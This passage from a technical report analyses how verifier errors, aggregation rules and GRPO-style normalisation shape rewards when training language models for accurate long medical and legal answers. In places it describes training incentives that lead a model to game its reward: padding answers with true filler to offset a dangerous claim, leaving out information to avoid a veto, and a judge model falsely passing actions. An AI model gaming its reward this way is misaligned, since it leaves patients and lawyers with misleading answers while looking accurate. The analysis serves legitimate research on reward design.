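So far, this report has scored answers A, B and C as if the verifier made no mistakes. Real verifiers sometimes reject a true claim (a *false alarm*) or accept a false one (a *miss*). The same error rate can have little effect on one aggregation rule and make another useless. The training algorithm then changes the rewards again by rescaling them within each group of answers before it updates the model.

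### False alarms

Suppose an answer makes 30 claims, all true, and the verifier has an independent 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The gate in the last row has a floor of 0, and three of the 30 claims would be critical errors if false.

| Rule | Correct score | Expected score with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Sum, credit and charge of 1 | 30 | 28.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 1.00 | 0.40 |
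| Gated average | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The all-or-nothing rule fails 60% of these flawless answers, because $0.97^{30}$ is about 0.40. A flawless answer with four claims passes 89% of the time, so even a model that never made a mistake would learn to write less. The gate fails far fewer flawless answers because only three claims can trigger it.

Averaging is robust for a simple reason. If the verifier rejects a share $a$ of true claims and accepts a share $m$ of false ones, an answer with true precision $P$ has an expected score of

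$$m + (1-a-m)P$$

If the error rates are the same for every kind of claim, the more accurate answer still has the higher expected score as long as $a + m$ is below 1. But if the verifier rejects true claims about obscure subjects more often, averaging trains the model to stick to well-documented subjects.

The larger the penalty for a rejected claim, the more a false alarm lowers the reward. If an accepted claim earns 1 and a rejected one loses $h$, a claim that is certain to be true has an expected value of $(1-a) - ah$, where $a$ is the false alarm rate. At a 3% false alarm rate, this is negative for any penalty above about 32. With the penalty of 24 from the NOHARM weights, the claim is still worth stating, but its expected value falls from 1 to 0.25.

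### Missed dangers

Suppose the verifier accepts answer A's claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin but flags the wrong year. The severity-weighted sum subtracts 24 for a severe error, and the gate has a floor of 0.

| Rule | A, danger caught | A, danger missed | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Sum, credit and charge of 1 | 16 | 18 | 10 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
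| Severity-weighted sum | −7 | 18 | 10 |
| Gated average | 0 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Missing the dangerous claim changes little under the average and the plain sum, which already ranked A above B. Under the severity-weighted sum and the gate, which ranked A below B, that single miss reverses the ranking. The all-or-nothing score stays at 0 only because A also gets the year wrong. If the dangerous claim were A's only error, missing it would raise the score from 0 to 1.

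Occasional random misses don't reverse the ranking on average. A's expected score overtakes B's only if the verifier misses the danger more than 68% of the time under the severity-weighted sum, or more than 79% under the gate. Consistently missing the same falsehood is much worse, because the verifier then rewards it in every answer where it appears, and training makes it more common.

### How often verifiers are wrong

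Amatya and colleagues also checked VeriScore's verdicts against their 300 hand-labelled claims. The two annotators had not seen those verdicts. On the claims where the annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and 65% of its rejections were correct. Even with the evidence in front of them, the annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of claims.

VeriScore can reject far more than 3% of the claims that deserve support, even if 97% of the claims it accepts deserve it. The false alarm rate also depends on the 65% figure for rejected claims and on how many claims VeriScore rejects in total. On general fact-seeking instructions, it accepted about 62% of the untrained model's claims. If 97% of those deserved support, and so did 35% of the claims it rejected, then VeriScore rejected about 18% of all the claims that deserved support. On biographies, where it accepted about 35%, the same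 calculation gives 40%. The miss rates, or the shares of unsupported claims it accepted, are low, at about 7% and 2%. These are rough estimates, because the audit pooled both kinds of prompt and the calculation relies on the cases where the annotators agreed.

At an 18% false alarm rate, fewer than 1 in 300 flawless 30-claim answers would pass an all-or-nothing rule if the errors were independent. The real figure would be higher if, as is probable, false alarms cluster on poorly documented subjects. Still, an all-or-nothing reward built on VeriScore's own verdicts, which the comparison of Binary RAR with the VeriScore reward did not test, might have rewarded very few answers. The limit on charges also drops sharply, to about 4.6 at an 18% rate. Above that limit, adding a claim that is certain to be true lowers the expected reward.

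The language model judge in *HealthCraft*, the simulated emergency department, misses more often. Dent reports a kappa of 0.553 for the judge's reliability. The paper describes this figure in one place as agreement on 100 runs graded twice, and in another as one judge's consistency in grading the same 100 criteria three times. Either way, the agreement is only moderate.

A second test shows that the judge erred mostly by passing the model wrongly. Dent rewrote 44 of the judge's criteria as automatic checks of the simulator's log, which records every order the model places. The judge and the log check gave the same verdict in 76% of 264 cases. In 46 of the 63 disagreements (73%), the judge had passed the model for an action that the log didn't show it completing. These passes, which Dent calls hallucinations by the judge, make up about 22% of the passes it gave on these criteria and account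 for five of the six disagreements about safety-critical criteria.

A typical *HealthCraft* task has about 12 criteria, so a false pass on an ordinary criterion adds about 0.08 to the reward. A false pass on a safety-critical one can raise the reward from 0 to nearly 1.

Automatic checks can be wrong too. An early version of the log check credited a model with attempting an order although it had never sent a valid request. Dent fixed this, but recommends using the log check in rewards for only 10 of the 44 criteria until physicians have reviewed others. The two methods had agreed on every run for those 10, so switching to the log check wouldn't have changed any recorded verdicts.

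### Looking for support or for contradiction

VeriScore raises many false alarms, partly because it requires support for every claim. When the search finds too little evidence, it rejects true claims. Binary RAR only looks for contradictions, so in that case it accepts false claims.

A verifier that requires support would reject 45% of the claims that Song and colleagues' annotators checked, while one that looks for contradictions would reject 3%. The choice of documents also matters. Amatya and colleagues found that the subject's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the biography claims that a web search had supported.

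Chen, Asai and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions also keeps a failed search from adding noise to the comparison between answers, because every answer to a prompt gets the same reward if all the retrieved documents are irrelevant. They also discarded training prompts for which they found fewer than three documents, since a verifier can't find contradictions without evidence.

For medical answers, this test works best on well-documented dangers. Many sources warn against combining ibuprofen with warfarin, so a decent search should find one that contradicts a false claim that the combination is safe. An invented dose for a rare drug could easily pass because no retrieved page mentions it. A designer could require support for claims that would be dangerous if false and look only for contradictions in the rest. This would confine most false alarms to the dangerous claims, where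 a missed error does the most harm, but the model might leave out some true and important statements that the search can't confirm.

### One very low score in a group

In the version of GRPO that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analyse, the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma} \quad\text{with}\quad \sigma^2 = \frac{(R_1-\mu)^2+\dots+(R_G-\mu)^2}{G}$$

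Here $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In an example group of eight answers, seven are safe, with rewards spaced evenly from 0.80 to 0.92, and the eighth contains a dangerous error. If the group contained only the seven safe answers, their advantages would span 3.0 from lowest to highest. The table shows the effect of adding the dangerous answer.

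| Reward of the dangerous answer | Its advantage | Range of the other seven advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.62 | 0.42 |
| −1 | −2.64 | 0.19 |
| −24 | −2.65 | 0.015 |
| −240 | −2.65 | 0.0015 |

The dangerous answer's advantage can't fall below $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation that divides it. Raising the penalty from 1 to 240 therefore does almost nothing more to discourage the dangerous answer, but it removes nearly all the difference between the safe answers' advantages. At −24, all seven safe answers have an advantage of about +0.38, so training makes the best and the worst of them more likely by almost the same amount.

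A larger penalty for a severe error can make training reinforce a lesser one. Suppose six answers score 0.86, one scores −8 for a moderate error and one scores −24 for a severe one. The answer with the moderate error has an advantage of −0.56, so training makes it less likely. If the answer with the severe error scores −240 instead, the group's average falls below −8. The advantage of the answer with the moderate error becomes +0.28, and training makes it more likely.

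### Leaving out the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which uses $R_i - \mu$ without dividing by $\sigma$. Chen and colleagues at Meta do the same, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues divide by $\sigma$. Under Dr. GRPO, in the group with a reward of −24, the dangerous answer's advantage becomes −21.75, and those of the safe answers range from +3.05 to +3.17. The safe answers keep their full difference of 0.12, and a larger penalty now has a larger effect.

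But one dangerous answer then pushes about 360 times as hard as any answer in a group of seven safe ones, where no advantage would exceed 0.06 in either direction. If the trainer limits the total size of each update, as many do, the dangerous answer can take up most of it, and the model learns little from the other prompts in the batch. A floor of −1 is easier to handle, because the dangerous answer gets an advantage of −1.63 and the safe ones get between +0.17 and +0.29.

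Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the verifier's false alarms when the answers are nearly equal in quality, because the standard deviation is then small. Suppose all eight answers are flawless, with 30 claims each, and the verifier wrongly rejects one claim in one of them. Under averaging, that answer scores 0.967 and the others score 1. Its advantage is −2.65 with the division, the same as for an answer that could cause a serious bleed, and −0.03 without it.

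On the other hand, the division gives more weight to rare failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a bias toward prompts that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, over evenly split ones. With pass-or-fail rewards and $k$ passing answers in a group of $G$, Bay and Yearick show that the update size is proportional to $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ under GRPO and to $\sigma^2$ under Dr. GRPO. A group with seven passes and one failure counts 66% as much as an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. The extra weight may be desirable if the one failure is a dangerous answer.

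There is little evidence on which version works better for long factual answers. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model scored 52.9% and 54.4% on school maths problems in two runs with Dr. GRPO, compared with 52.6% with standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO's average lead is smaller than the gap between its two runs. The rewards were also based on whether answers were right or wrong, without the extreme penalties that make the division matter most.

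Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token of a false sentence in a 1,000-token answer gets a fifth of the weight it would get in a 200-token answer with the same advantage. A model can therefore dilute its errors in the update as well as in the average. Dr. GRPO prevents the dilution in the update by removing the length division. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it also drops the KL penalty. That could be harmful with an all-or-nothing reward, because that penalty kept Binary RAR's answers informative. Either change can be made without the other, and the Meta system keeps a KL term.

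### Groups that teach nothing

A group whose answers all get the same reward teaches the model nothing. When each answer passes with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Bay and Yearick applied this to the measured success rates of 215,608 maths problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no training signal for this reason.

An all-or-nothing rule works worse on long answers. At 90% accuracy per claim, an answer with 30 claims is clean only 4.2% of the time, so about 71% of groups of eight contain no clean answer. If the verifier also rejects 3% of true claims, that share rises to 87%. For a model with 95% accuracy and a verifier that rejects no true claims, the share is 14%. With the same verifier and 90% accuracy, increasing the group size to 64 lowers the share to about 6%, but each prompt needs eight times as many answers and verifications.

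DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers all get the same reward and samples more prompts to replace them, which fills the batch with useful comparisons. Under an all-or-nothing rule, though, most of the discarded prompts would be those where the model always makes an error, so it would keep training on questions that it can already sometimes answer without one.

Graded rewards such as the average rarely produce exact ties. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) compared a graded reward with an all-or-nothing one on financial questions, using Qwen3-8B. The graded reward gave consistently higher faithfulness to the source documents, and training was steadier and converged within 2,000 steps. Chen, Asai and colleagues found the opposite when they compared Binary RAR with graded rewards. The number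 of silent groups may explain part of the difference, since more answers pass when the verifier looks only for contradictions, but the tasks and verifiers also differed.

### One number for every word

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the dangerous answer's −2.65 applies to the false reassurance and to every correct sentence, including the advice on when to see a doctor.

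Much of this damage cancels out. If all eight answers contain the same advice about seeing a doctor, the seven safe answers push it up by 0.38 each, for a total of 2.65, which roughly offsets the push down from the dangerous answer. The false reassurance appears only in the dangerous answer, so nothing offsets its penalty. A single number per answer can work because of this cancellation. The cancellation fails for true claims that appear only in answers with errors. Under an all-or-nothing rule, these tend to be the finer details, because long answers contain more details and fail more often. If one short answer passes and seven long ones fail, training makes the short answer more likely and pushes down every true detail found only in the long ones.

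*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a related problem when training combines several rewards. The penalty for one error is spread over the whole answer, and credit from the other rewards can outweigh it. Its method runs the finished answer through the model twice, with and without the information a verifier used, and concentrates the reward on the tokens whose predicted probabilities differ most between the two runs.

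### Rewarding claims and sentences separately

If each claim has its own verdict, the trainer can attach that verdict to the words that state the claim. Fine-grained RLHF did this in 2023, using feedback on parts of an answer instead of the whole. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) notes that some methods collect sentence-level human feedback directly, but more estimate token-level rewards from judgments of whole answers.

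FactAlign trains a model to be factually accurate using KTO, a method that learns from individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable, without needing pairs to compare. It adds a second term to the training objective that does the same for individual sentences, based on whether their claims pass a fact check. A sentence can therefore be treated as undesirable even when the answer containing it is desirable, and vice versa.

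The evidence for the sentence-level term is thin. Amatya and colleagues measured 73.0% precision for the released model and 67.5% for its starting model, and the released model stayed ahead when they replaced web search with a Wikipedia index. But the version they retrained without the general conversation data got worse, as did the version trained without it in the original paper. The gain depends on that data, so the sentence-level term alone can't explain it.

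*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) builds the idea into GRPO. Its method, FSPO, starts from the whole answer's advantage $A$ and reverses the sign for any sentence whose verdict disagrees with it:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{sentence}} = \begin{cases} -A & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and the sentence is false, or } A<0 \text{ and it is true} \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In answer A, which has an advantage of −2.65, the advice about seeing a doctor would get +2.65 and the false reassurance would keep −2.65. A wrong verdict is harmful here because it completely reverses the direction in which training pushes a sentence.

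*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to split the model's reasoning into single facts, because a sentence can mix true and false ones, and to record which tokens each fact came from. A verifier scores each fact from −1 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). To limit the effect of wrong verdicts, the system then removes the most relevant evidence and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't rest on the evidence, so it gets a low reliability weight $w$. In a pilot with three verifiers, verdicts that depended more on the evidence were more often correct.

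For a fact with score $r$ in an answer with advantage $A$, the new advantage is

$$\bar{A} = (1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|$$

Suppose the answer's advantage is −1. A true warning with $r = 0.9$ and $w = 0.8$ gets +0.52, so training reinforces it even though the answer as a whole did badly. A false reassurance with $r = -0.9$ and the same reliability gets −0.92. If the verdict on the warning is unreliable, with $w = 0.2$, the warning gets −0.62, which is closer to the answer's advantage.

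The reliability weight should reduce the damage from VeriScore-style false alarms, since removing evidence changes little when none of it was relevant. But removing evidence also changes little for a fabricated claim that no document mentions, so the method would discount that claim's penalty too. Xie and colleagues report that *FARCA* significantly improves factuality on models with 3 billion parameters while preserving their general reasoning. They apply the factual verdicts to the reasoning that precedes answers to short questions, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the text of a long medical answer. *BALTO* (2026) calls token-level rewards for reducing hallucination underexplored.

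Separate rewards would remove one major weakness of averages and sums, because the false reassurance would still be pushed down however many true sentences about ankles surround it. But both FSPO and *FARCA* multiply each claim's push by the size of the answer's advantage. In a silent group that advantage is 0, so the claims get no push, however clear their verdicts are. Pairing these methods with an all-or-nothing reward would therefore leave most of their detail unused.

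Filler also remains a problem, because a true but useless sentence can be reinforced individually. Omissions have no tokens to penalize. Answer C never mentions ibuprofen, so only a reward for the whole answer, based on a list of what it should contain, can teach the model to add the warning.

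## Should one dangerous error decide the score of a medical or legal answer?

Under a gate or a weakest-link rule, one dangerous claim sets the score of the whole answer, and correct claims can't raise it. Averages and sums let correct claims make up for a dangerous one. The choice depends partly on how the rules behave in training and partly on how a dangerous claim affects the reader.

### Why it should

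A patient on warfarin who reads answer A and takes ibuprofen may bleed, and the good advice about ice does nothing to stop the bleeding. Averaging still lets the good advice offset the bad in the score.

The true claims can also make the false one more dangerous. A patient who has just read accurate advice about rest and swelling has more reason to believe the next sentence. Wu and colleagues similarly note that a system's high accuracy can make doctors more likely to accept an error without noticing, because of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output).

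If correct claims make a reader more likely to trust a dangerous error, adding them can leave the reader worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient has a 0.3 probability of following the reassurance about ibuprofen if it stands alone and a 0.5 probability if it comes after 18 correct claims. If each correct claim provides 1 unit of benefit and taking ibuprofen causes 100 units of harm, the correct claims add 18 units of benefit and 20 units of expected harm.

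Other answers work as chains, where the conclusion depends on every claim before it. "The decision arrived on 3 March and you have 30 days to appeal, so you must file by 2 April" is useless if the period is really 21 days, even though the arrival date is correct. Multiplying the verdicts, or taking the lowest, is the right way to score a chain like this. But most long answers are chains only in places, so the argument supports a strict rule for the claims behind one conclusion rather than for the whole answer, much like ProRubric's groups of criteria.

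### Why it shouldn't

A false claim does no direct harm if it changes nobody's behaviour, and readers don't act on every claim. The doctors in the NOHARM study often ignored the model's good recommendations, and presumably ignored some bad ones too. A patient might also ignore bad advice to take ibuprofen if a pharmacist has already told them to avoid it.

A veto also ignores probability. Two critical errors get the same score even if one is far more likely to injure somebody.

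The most practical objection to a veto on false claims is that it encourages a model to leave information out. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so a veto could prevent some harm from false claims but increase the more common harm from omissions.

### What expected harm says about both

Let $V$ be the value of the rest of the answer to the reader, $q$ the probability that the dangerous claim leads the reader to do something harmful that they would not otherwise have done, and $H$ the average harm if they do it. The answer is then worth

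$$V - qH$$

Answer A has $V = 18$ if we count one unit for each correct claim and ignore the wrong year. With $q = 0.5$, a harm of 24 subtracts 12 and leaves the answer worth 6. A harm of 100 subtracts 50 and leaves it worth −32, so the patient would have been better off with no answer. The answer breaks even at a harm of 36.

At a harm of 24, the dangerous answer, A, is worth 6 to the patient, slightly more than C, which is worth 4. The error is still unacceptable, because deleting the sentence that contains it would raise A to 18. B is better than A and C as written, since its 15 correct claims are worth 15 before counting the bleeding that its warning prevents.

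Domination can follow from the size of the harm alone. Suppose no answer to the patient's question could contain more than $V_{\max}$ units of useful advice. Whenever

$$qH > V_{\max}$$

every answer with the dangerous claim is worth less than every harmless answer, including an empty one. With $V_{\max} = 20$ and $q = 0.5$, any harm above 40 is enough. This ranking comes from an ordinary sum of benefits and harms, with no minimum, product or gate.

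Filler could offset a dangerous error under the summing rules because the formula gave each true sentence about ankles a full unit of credit, even though the hundredth one doesn't help the patient. The formula measured the benefit incorrectly, but adding benefits to harms is not wrong in itself.

A large harm alone doesn't justify a strict veto, which ranks the dangerous answer last for any $V$ and any $q$ above zero. If only one reader in a thousand would act on a claim with a harm of 100, the expected harm is 0.1, a tenth of the value of one correct claim. A strict veto would still give up all 18 units of value to avoid that harm. Few people accept that trade elsewhere. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs with rare fatal side effects when the benefit is large enough.

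In training, a gate also makes the penalty for a dangerous error depend, oddly, on the quality of the rest of the answer. With a floor of 0, an excellent answer that would have scored 0.90 loses 0.90, while a poor one that would have scored 0.20 loses only 0.20. The harm to the patient doesn't shrink because the rest of the answer is bad. The credibility argument partly supports the larger penalty, since readers are more likely to believe an error in an excellent answer, but nobody chose the numbers for that reason.

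The worst outcome is much the same for all three answers, so caution about the worst case doesn't justify the veto. A patient might ignore B's warning and bleed, and a patient who reads C might take ibuprofen because the answer didn't advise against it. A weakest-link rule separates the answers only because it compares their worst claims instead of their worst outcomes, which is also why it misses the danger of C's omission.

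### Ten sound authorities, an invented case and a wrong deadline

A lawyer asks a model for a memo on whether a client can still sue. The memo cites ten real authorities correctly, cites one case that doesn't exist, and gives the wrong filing deadline. If these are the memo's 12 claims, its precision is 10/12 = 0.83. Fixing either error raises precision to 0.92, while an all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 until the model fixes both. Neither rule helps the model learn which error matters more.

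The invented case looks worse, and errors of this kind make the news. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, one of the defence lawyer's briefs cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. In a later opinion, she also awarded nearly $39,000 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem.

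Other courts have responded less drastically. The Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief with at least 15 invented cases and at least nine invented quotations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026). The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs, for more than 24 fake citations. According to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys For Fake Citations*, the lawyers never seriously answered the court's questions, so the court presumably doesn't know whether they used AI.

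*Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026, is at the mild end. The lawyer had copied two nonexistent cases from another brief. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) explains that the court only admonished him because the error was unintentional, he was contrite, and he had cited the cases for a legal standard that nobody disputed.

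The number of invented cases alone doesn't explain these differences. The New York lawyer filed another invented case after the court had challenged him, and admitted that he never personally checked his citations. The Sixth Circuit lawyers defied an order to explain themselves, and one or both had a disciplinary record. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-invented authorities but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility. Much of the harm in the worst cases therefore came from what lawyers did after the model's error, so a severity weight based on the largest sanction would overstate the harm one invented citation usually does.

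These decisions can't show how often legal AI tools invent cases, because a court learns of an invented case only when someone files it and someone else notices.

### Which error should dominate

An invented case is easy to detect because searching a legal database for its name and reference will fail to find it. The error is often easy to correct, too. In a New York bankruptcy case in 2026, opposing counsel spotted invented citations in an emergency motion and told the other side, which then reported its errors to the court. But lawyers don't always check. Opposing counsel in *Dec* missed both invented cases, and the Seventh Circuit criticised them for it.

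A lawyer can't tell whether a deadline is right just by reading the answer. To check it, the lawyer has to work out which event started the period, which rule applies and whether an exception extends it. If nobody does this, the error may go unnoticed until the real deadline has passed.

The harm from a wrong deadline depends on which deadline it is. The Oregon lawyer had already obtained many extensions for his brief, and nothing in the record showed that the court had told him it would refuse another. But a client who misses the last day to sue usually loses the claim, however strong it was. The direction of the error also matters, because a date that is too late can end the case, while one that is too early makes the lawyer hurry.

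The table puts invented numbers on these differences. The harm is whatever remains after any correction the court would allow.

| Error | Chance that nobody catches it in time | Harm if nobody does | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case on an undisputed point | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Invented case behind the main argument | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |
| Late date for a brief, extension likely | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
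| Last day to sue, given too early | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Last day to sue, given too late | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |

In this memo, the wrong deadline should dominate the score if the date given is too late. The invented case would do the lawyer less harm, even if the lawyer never checked a citation, which would raise the top two probabilities to 1. The ranking would reverse if the court could easily extend the deadline and the main argument depended on the invented case. "Wrong deadline" and "invented citation" are therefore both too broad to be categories on a severity scale.

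The best argument for letting the invented case decide the score is that it is evidence about the rest of the memo. If the model made up one authority, a lawyer who hasn't checked the other ten has good reason to doubt them and set the whole memo aside. This argument carries less weight in a training reward, because the verifier has already judged the other ten and there is no need to infer their quality from one bad citation.

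Invented cases are easier to penalize reliably for the same reasons that they are less harmful. A database lookup gives few false alarms, so a large penalty for invented cases would rarely fall on a citation of a real case. Deadlines are hard for a verifier to check for the same reasons they are hard for a lawyer. The verifier is therefore more likely to misjudge a deadline error, even though that error most deserves to decide the score.

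### Professional examinations that fail people for one error

Medical educators have argued for decades about whether good performance on one part of an exam should make up for poor performance on another. Many clinical schools use an *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), in which candidates perform a short task at each of a series of stations, such as examining an actor who plays a patient. Under *compensatory* scoring, only the total matters, while *conjunctive* scoring adds requirements that candidates must meet however high their total is.

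*Conjunctive standards in OSCEs* (Homer and Russell, 2021) points out that a candidate could in principle pass a purely compensatory exam after failing most of its stations. It cites research in which expert judges strongly opposed full compensation in high-stakes clinical exams. In interviews for *Using cultural historical activity theory to reflect on the sociocultural complexities*, most examiners at a medical school called safe practice essential for passing, although the marking criteria didn't list it. Some examiners lacked guidance and made up their own standards.

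Other programmes write the rule down. *The Storm Within* reports that nursing students at Oslo Metropolitan University need 60% at each station, but fail and must repeat the whole exam if they commit a "red flag" error, such as injecting a patient without checking who it is. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a Nigerian training course on contraceptive devices that required 80% of the ordinary steps and 100% of the critical ones. Trainees who failed got extra teaching and another try.

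Critical errors can reveal problems that a total score misses. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) studied a year of results from an American dental licensing exam. Candidates failed automatically if they drilled so deep that the tooth needed a crown instead of a filling, but lost only a mark if they left a slightly wrong shape. In the three procedures that had both kinds of error, candidates failed 31 times, and in 22 of those cases they had enough marks to pass and failed only because of a critical error. The two kinds of error were moderately correlated overall (0.38), but hardly at all in one type of filling (0.06).

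Written exams have given the opposite result. Tweed, Stein and colleagues (2017), in *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information*, describe older studies in which the number of dangerous answers rose with the number of wrong ones, so counting them separately added nothing. The candidates didn't know that dangerous answers would count, which may have affected how they guessed. If a language model's dangerous errors also rose with its other errors, training for plain precision would reduce both, but the dental results are a reason not to rely on this.

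### How reliable a single critical failure is

Examiners in the same dental exam often disagreed about errors. They flagged 280 critical errors, but a second examiner confirmed only 111 of them (40%), and only 23% of ordinary errors were confirmed. The exam counted an error only if at least two examiners saw it, which protected candidates from one examiner's mistake, although some of the unconfirmed errors may have been real. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker observe in a related article that a critical item carries the same stakes as the entire exam. Homer and Russell consider "killer stations", which a candidate must pass to pass the exam, hard to defend because a decision based on one station isn't reliable enough.

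Tweed and colleagues tried a more forgiving rule on 330 medical students in New Zealand. Students would fail if they gave more than two moderately or highly unsafe answers out of 20 with high certainty, and none did. Only four answers in the study were highly unsafe and given with high certainty, and Tweed and colleagues suggest that even these may have been keyboard errors. Twenty questions are too few to measure something this rare. The clinicians who graded the wrong options for safety also agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.29, which leaves some doubt about what "unsafe" measured.

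Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, estimated how often a rule that requires passing every part of an assessment fails competent students. Students at Heidelberg had to pass two written exams and an OSCE separately. Each exam was fairly reliable. Using a statistical model of 147 students' results, they estimated that 2.3% were truly below standard in at least one part, and that the rule would catch about 83% of them. It would also fail 3.5% of the competent students. Because there were so many more competent students, only 36% of those who failed would truly be below standard.

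If students could retake each part twice without learning anything in between, wrongful failures fell to 0.2%, but more than half of the students below standard eventually passed.

A softer rule limits how many stations a candidate may fail, without making any single station decisive. Britain uses this rule for PLAB2, an 18-station exam for doctors who trained abroad. Homer (2023), in *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments*, analysed about 18,500 candidates and found that the number of stations passed was almost as reliable as the total score (0.73 against 0.76). In his preferred version, about a quarter of failures came from the station requirement alone. Such a rule can also make no difference. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports that 9 of 13 trainees passed a surgical exam with or without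 a requirement to pass half of the stations.

Basing a decision on many judgments reduces the effect of strict and lenient examiners. Homer (2024), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, estimated that differences between examiners cause about 5% of candidates to pass wrongly and another 5% to fail wrongly at a typical station. Over the whole exam, wrongful passes fell to 0.4% and wrongful failures to 3.3%.

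None of these results transfers directly to a language model's answer. An OSCE candidate who does and says nothing fails the station, so the exam's veto doesn't reward silence the way a veto on false claims can. Wrongly failing a student is also a serious injustice, whereas a wrong reward for one answer is noise that may average out over thousands of others. But the precautions could easily be copied, by applying a gate only after two independent verdicts or only after a second doubtful flag.

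### What each side can reply

Defenders of the veto can accept the argument about expected harm and still object that nobody knows $q$ or $H$. Training makes this problem worse, because if the penalty for an error is too low, the model will learn to offset it by adding filler. With a veto, one only has to decide whether the error is critical, without estimating how bad it is.

The critic's best answer is to cap the total credit for correct claims and subtract more than that cap for each critical error, much as *ProMedical* does. One critical error then outweighs all the correct claims, which both sides either want or can accept. They still disagree only about whether a verifier can count critical errors reliably.

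Defenders of the veto can answer the complaint about silence by adding missing warnings to the list of critical errors, which would make C fail along with A. But a longer list gives the verifier more chances to be wrong. With ten critical conditions and an independent 3% false alarm rate on each, 26% of flawless answers would fail. A broad definition may have lowered the pass rate for one procedure in the dental exam. The organisers declared every error in root canal work critical, and the pass rate there was 80%, compared with 94% to 96% for the other procedures, although root canals may simply be harder.

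Some people would defend the veto without appealing to expected harm, because they think causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one. "First, do no harm" is often read that way. On this view, a false reassurance deserves a larger penalty than silence even if both lead to the same number of injuries. Wu and colleagues take a broader view of medical safety, which includes preventing and removing harm. Even someone who rejects their view needs a further argument for an unlimited penalty, since causing an injury might be only twice as bad as failing to prevent one.

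### Releasing an answer and rewarding one

A *release standard* determines whether an answer may reach a reader, or whether a company may offer a model to the public at all, while a training reward determines which of several answers the model should become more likely to write. The same error can reasonably be enough to block release but carry only a finite penalty in the training reward.

Suppose 232 of a model's 10,000 answers are dangerous, and a verifier has the error rates that Möltner and colleagues estimated for the Heidelberg rule. The verifier would flag 192 of the dangerous answers and 340 safe ones. This could work well as a check before release. The system could hold back all 532 flagged answers, delete or correct the suspect sentence in each, or ask a clinician to review them. This would stop 192 dangerous answers and cause some delay for 340 patients whose answers were safe.

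Nearly two thirds of the flags are wrong, but a dangerous answer is still about 24 times as likely as a safe one to get a flag. If the false alarms fall at random during training, they mostly cancel out over many updates, and the model learns to avoid the dangerous claim. If they fall mainly on one kind of content, such as correct warnings with unusual wording, the model learns to avoid that content too, whereas a release check that makes the same mistake delays some good answers.

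Unlike a training reward, a release check also doesn't need to distinguish between bad answers. It can block an answer with one dangerous error just as it blocks an answer with five, because neither should reach the patient.

A system can apply "no dangerous errors" as a rule to each answer it checks, but testing can't establish that a whole model makes none, so even a strict release standard for a model has to be a rate. If testers find no dangerous errors in 3,000 answers, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 answers contain one. Even that assumes they missed nothing and chose questions like the ones real users ask. At that rate, a model that answers a million questions could still give up to about 1,000 dangerous answers.

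When the training reward and the release check use different standards, training can encourage answers that the check then blocks. This will happen often if the reward gives too much credit for the material around a dangerous claim. A designer can reduce the mismatch by using the same list of critical errors in both places and changing only what happens when the verifier finds one.

For the legal memo, a release system could look up every citation automatically and require a lawyer to confirm the deadline before anyone relies on the memo. The training reward could then penalize the late deadline much more than the invented case, because a lookup will catch most invented cases, but a tired lawyer may approve a wrong date. It should still penalize the invented case somewhat, because deleting the citation before release leaves the argument that relied on it unsupported.
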